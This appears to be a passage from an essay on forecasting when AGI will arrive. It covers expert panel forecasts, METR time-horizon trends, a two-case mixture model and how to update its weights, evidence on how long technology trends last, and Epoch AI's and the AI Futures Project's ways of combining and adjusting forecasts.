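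The superforecasters' answers also suggest that opinion has shifted toward earlier dates since the 2022 tournament. Participants in that tournament gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, while the 2026 panel's answers imply at least a 40% chance of reaching its own milestone by 2047. The questions and the groups differ, so changed opinions may not explain the whole increase.

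The underlying ability could arrive before the milestone is met. A company might keep such a system for its own use, in which case it would not count, or panellists might disagree for years about whether a system qualified. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report after an error involving a question that asked people to predict what a panel would say.

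The panel also forecast the best 80% time horizon, which is much easier to check. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Asked when the figure would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from the Mythos result, so even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the figure would get there in early 2027.

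The experts seem to have underestimated short-run progress, as the tournament's participants did in 2022. This is some reason to expect AGI earlier than they do, but it does not refute their date. An expert might accept a three-year correction on software tasks and still doubt that progress on them indicates how soon AI will be able to do every office job. The panel also answered before AI's mathematical results of the summer and autumn.

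The panel's members had already begun to expect larger effects. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average forecast was a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the median answers imply. The gap may come from comparing an average with medians. If it doesn't, many panellists must think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

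## How to weigh a prior against a trend

The expert panel knew about both the slow history of AI research and its fast recent progress, but their answers don't show how much weight they gave to each. A forecaster can make the weights explicit with a mixture, which means forecasting one date for the case in which the trend continues all the way to AGI and another for the case in which it doesn't, then averaging the two forecasts, weighted by how likely each case seems.

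### A mixture of two cases

In case A, the measured trend continues until it reaches the threshold for AGI. The chance of AGI is 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2032. In case B, the trend stops before the threshold, and AGI requires something else, such as a new idea. The chance of AGI is then 2% a year from the end of 2026.

These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to some earlier results. Extrapolating time horizons from 27 hours to a work-year gave dates between autumn 2028 and mid-2030, and case A adds some time because AGI may need more than that. The 2% in case B is about the yearly rate that the panel's answers imply until 2039. Davidson's calendar-year prior gives only about 0.3%.

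If w is the weight on case A, the chance of AGI by a given date is

P = w × (chance in case A) + (1 − w) × (chance in case B)

Under case B, the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2032 is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. Weighting this equally with case A's 90% gives an overall chance of 51%. For case A's other dates, the table uses the lognormal curve through its two stated points.

| Weight on case A | AGI by the end of 2032 | Date by which the chance reaches 10% | Median | Date by which the chance reaches 90% |
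|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74% | Mid-2028 | 2030 | 2061 |
| 0.5 | 51% | Autumn 2028 | 2032 | 2106 |
| 0.2 | 27% | Spring 2029 | 2050 | 2129 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the median moves by 20 years but the 10% date moves by only about nine months. Case A supplies most of the early probability, so even a weight of 0.2 on it is enough to reach 10% quickly. People who disagree strongly about the trend can therefore agree that AGI might arrive before 2030. They will differ on how likely that is, since the chance by the end of 2029 is 41% in the top row and 15% in the bottom row.

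With equal weights, the hazard rate rises to about 17% in 2029 and falls to about 3% by 2036. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast had a similar peak, and Erdil's latest numbers also imply a high rate followed by a lower one. Some doubt about whether a fast trend will lead to transformative AI is enough to produce this shape.

### How the weight should change

The weight on case A should rise when something happens that case A made more likely than case B did. Suppose that another year on trend is certain in case A and 80% likely in case B. Three such years are then certain in case A and 0.8³, or 51%, likely in case B. A weight of 0.5 becomes

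0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.51) ≈ 0.66

This is a modest change for three years of evidence, because case B also gave the trend a fair chance of lasting that long.

The calculation leaves out whether AGI has arrived. If the trend holds until the end of 2029 but there is still no AGI, that is evidence too. The probability of no AGI by then was 50% under case A and 94% under case B. Including this evidence brings the weight on case A back down to 0.51, so the two kinds of evidence almost cancel. The forecaster has learned that the trend is durable, but also that the threshold is probably further away than assumed in case A.

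Davidson shows why a forecaster who averages several models has to keep updating the weights. In one example, a button is equally likely to make a sound on half of all presses or never to make one. Someone who never updates those weights gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But this contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button never works, and an opponent could exploit the contradiction with a series of bets.

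He applied this to his own prior by starting with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, the failure to build AGI had cut the weight on 1/10 from a third to about 7%. The updated weights gave a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed fixed.

In the mixture above, the largest revision comes if AGI is late. A forecaster who begins with a weight of 0.8 on case A and sees no AGI by the end of 2032 should lower the weight to 0.31, which moves the median from 2030 to about 2048. Similarly, the AI Futures Project told a reader it thought new data should usually make it more confident in its forecasts, but slower progress than expected might make it less confident, because the remaining probability would be spread over many more years.

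A single year off trend can also matter more than several years on trend. Few people who believe in a trend think it is certain to hold every year, so suppose case A gives each year a 95% chance of being on trend and case B still gives 80%. One year on trend raises the weight on case A from 0.5 to 0.54. One year off trend is four times as likely in case B, so it lowers the weight on case A from 0.5 to 0.2, and it would take about eight years on trend to bring it back to 0.5.

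### Evidence that both cases predict

Many AI results, however impressive, should hardly change the weight. If case A gives a 95% chance that benchmark scores will rise a lot next year and case B gives 90%, then seeing them rise moves the weight on case A only from 0.5 to 0.51. This is why the benchmark results of 2025 did little to settle the disagreement between people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late.

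The reason for believing in case B also matters. Someone who thinks companies will run short of chips or money expects the trend to slow, and should change their mind if it doesn't. But someone who thinks METR's tasks are too unlike ordinary jobs may expect the trend on those tasks to continue indefinitely. For that person, three more years on trend are almost as likely in case B as in case A. They would learn more from a test on work that lasts for months, or from an AI that learns a new job the way a person does.

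Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked with the same model and much of the same evidence, but a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that their forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. The commenter asked which milestones would settle the difference. Lifland disputed measuring the gap by the ratio of their expected waits, as the commenter had, but agreed that the situation was somewhat concerning. Neither forecaster named a milestone in reply. If two forecasters can't name a result that one expects and the other doesn't, more data may not change either forecast.

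Kokotajlo took a better approach in December 2025, when he listed in advance what would change his mind, according to the AI Futures Project. He would take fourfold or greater growth in AI revenue in 2026 as a sign of earlier dates, and only a doubling as a sign of later ones. He also wanted to know whether AI systems were getting better at using extra time on a task, as people do. At the time, he thought benchmark progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two. METR's November 2026 results showed no slowdown, which is stronger evidence because he had expected one.

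### How long technology trends last

The starting weight on case A is the probability that the trend continues and that reaching the threshold means AGI has arrived. A forecaster who gives the first an 80% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first holds, should give case A a weight of 0.48. Data on other technologies are relevant only to whether the trend continues.

Gott's rule gives METR's seven-year-old trend in time horizons a 70% chance of lasting three more years and a 54% chance of lasting six. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a new trend about three years old, the chances fall to 50% and 33%.

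This rule uses only the trend's age. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the record of other technologies. They took the past costs of 53 products, including transistors, solar panels, milk and many industrial chemicals. For every possible starting date, they used only the previous six years of data to extend each trend by up to 20 years, then compared the result with the actual costs. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts.

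Their model treats progress as a steady drift with a random shock each year. The shocks add up, so a forecast gets worse with time even if the drift never changes. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from estimating the drift from a short record. The second is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the record. With seven years of data, the typical error is about 2.4 times as large ten years ahead as three years ahead.

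The actual errors grew in this way but were larger than the simplest version of the model predicted, because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond found clear cases where a trend changed direction, but these changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to about 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though they had less data to test this.

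Case A needs the trend to last only three to six years, which is well within the range where the forecasts were unbiased. The study therefore supports a fairly high chance that the trend will continue for that long. It doesn't supply a yearly rate at which trends break, and there are reasons to expect AI's trend to be less reliable than the average one in the study:

- The researchers chose their data mainly by what was available. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.
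- Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by a little over half each year. Time horizons have been growing tenfold a year.
- The study measured the cost of products that already worked. Cheaper solar panels are still solar panels, whereas AGI requires AI to do things that it can't do yet.

Trends can also break upwards. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress on the old trend. But AI Impacts (2015) mostly investigated cases that looked likely to contain such jumps, so it treats the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that about four of the 50 technologies it looked at would show a jump that large under closer study, and its author suspected that even this was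 too high.

A software-only singularity would be an upward break of this kind, and a forecaster can add it as a third case. If the forecaster gives it a weight of 0.1, assumes it would bring AGI by the end of 2028, and splits the remaining weight equally between cases A and B, the chance of AGI by that date rises from 13% to 22%. The chance by the end of 2032 rises only from 51% to 56%, because case A already puts most of its probability before then.

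### How forecasters combine their evidence

Davidson thought that a prior like his was of little use where people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are going. For example, a forecast of how many transistors will fit on a chip should extend the trend. The two sides disagree about whether AGI can be forecast this way, since time horizons measure progress well but nobody knows how much progress AGI requires.

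He suggested several kinds of evidence that should move the forecast:

- The abilities of current AI systems matter most for the next few years. How far they should move the forecast depends on how large the remaining gap looks, how fast systems are improving, how steady that improvement is likely to be, and how much the forecaster trusts these judgements.
- Surveys of experts and other forecasting models should pull the forecast towards their own dates, more strongly the more the forecaster trusts them. In 2021 both gave higher chances for the coming decades than his prior did.
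- Economic history could move the forecast either way. Income per person in the United States has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that AI will soon speed it up. But several models fitted to the much longer record of world output predict faster growth this century.

A forecaster who follows this advice today and adjusts for both METR's trend and a 2026 expert survey partly counts the same evidence twice, because the surveyed experts have seen METR's results.

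Epoch AI's weighted average of timeline models is a mixture too. The staff based each model's weight on how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

| Model | Weight | Transformative AI or AGI by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past shifts to much faster economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
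| The Median Group's count of insights | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
| Detailed simulation of a human brain | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Weighted average | – | 27% | 2089 |

Epoch AI's staff disagreed considerably about how much weight to give each model. One gave biological anchors 0.83 and Davidson's prior 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is about 41% with the first person's weights and about 26% with the second's. Epoch AI stressed that the weights showed how much its staff trusted each model, not what they believed overall.

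Epoch AI separately averaged forecasts that people had made by judgement, using whatever evidence they liked. The median of that average was 2045, 44 years earlier. Epoch AI thought that most of these forecasters were relying on recent progress in machine learning and on trends in research inputs. One of the groups, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, had recently moved its dates much earlier, largely because its members had come to trust general base rates less and models of AI itself more, which amounts to raising the weight on case A in the mixture.

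Epoch AI also warned that the method of averaging can affect the result even more than the weights do. It averaged the models' probabilities directly, but combined the judgement-based forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds (multiplying the odds together and taking a root). With equal weights on cases A and B, direct averaging gives a 69% chance of AGI by the end of 2050, while the geometric mean gives 99%. In case A, AGI is almost certain by then, and multiplying by such extreme odds overwhelms the doubt in case B. Direct averaging is the right choice here because the forecaster thinks that one of the two cases is true but doesn't know which.

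### Allowing for what a model leaves out

In December 2025, Lifland moved his median date for the automated coder from the AI Futures Model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and the date by which he gave it a 90% chance of arriving from 2062 to 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. He did so because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, which was justified when errors were later found in that model.

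Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance that AI would transform events by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. His adjustment differed from Lifland's because Lifland expected unknown factors mostly to cause delay, while Kokotajlo thought they could either slow progress or speed it up.

In August 2026 their colleague Brendan Halstead found the model too confident, as the AI Futures Project reports. He cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. Putting a weight of 0.85 on the model and 0.15 on a case like B gives almost the same result, about 61% and 79%. His adjustment is therefore equivalent to a roughly one in seven chance that the model is badly wrong and the wait will be long.

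In the same update, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar answers. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because different methods can make the same error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts of a technology's cost based on its trend over time with forecasts based on the total amount produced. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If chip supplies ran short, all three of the AI Futures Project's methods would probably give dates that were too early. The group also acknowledged that a subconscious bias towards its existing views might have affected its choice of inputs, although it tried not to look at the results first.

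### Mistakes in setting the weight

A common mistake is to count the slow pace of past research twice. The 2% a year in case B already reflects how long hard research usually takes. If a forecaster also lowers the weight on case A from 0.5 to 0.2 for the same reason, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 falls from 51% to 27%. Davidson warns against a similar error in his own framework, which is to give a rule a low starting weight because it predicted AGI before 2020. The update on past failures will lower that weight anyway.

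Rapid recent growth can also be counted twice. A forecaster might use the growth of 2024 to 2026 to set the early dates in case A, and then raise the weight on case A because of the same growth. Writing down which evidence set the dates and which set the weight helps to avoid this. Halstead did something similar when he considered whether AI's unreliable judgement would hold back the automation of coding. He noted that unreliable judgement had already reduced the measured uplift, so the trend should include its effect unless the problem grew worse.

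Another mistake is to choose a reference class after seeing what forecast it gives. Someone who expects a long wait can point to fusion power or, like Erdil, to the internet, and someone who expects a short one can point to transistors. Using several classes, as Davidson recommends, makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the forecaster still chooses how much weight to give each class.

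A better safeguard is to test the method on cases whose outcomes played no part in choosing it. Farmer and Lafond did this for trends, although they dropped some technologies. Davidson proposed a test for priors that would collect the inventions people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century and check how well his method would have predicted them, but he left it for future research. Until somebody does it, only trend extrapolation has a measured record, which covers periods of up to 20 years.

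Forecasters and their readers also often treat the median as the whole forecast. The mixture's median is especially unstable. Lowering the weight on case A from 0.8 to 0.5 moves it by only two years, but lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves it by eleven, to 2043. Once case A can't supply half of the probability by itself, case B has to supply the rest. Case B adds less than two percentage points a year, so a small change of mind about the weights can look like a dramatic revision of the forecast.

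The median can also be an unlikely year. With a weight of 0.2 on case A, the median is 2050, but AGI is about seven times as likely to arrive in 2029 as in 2050. A reader told only the median would not guess that the forecast gives a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. Erdil's latest forecast, with a median of 2040, has a similar split.
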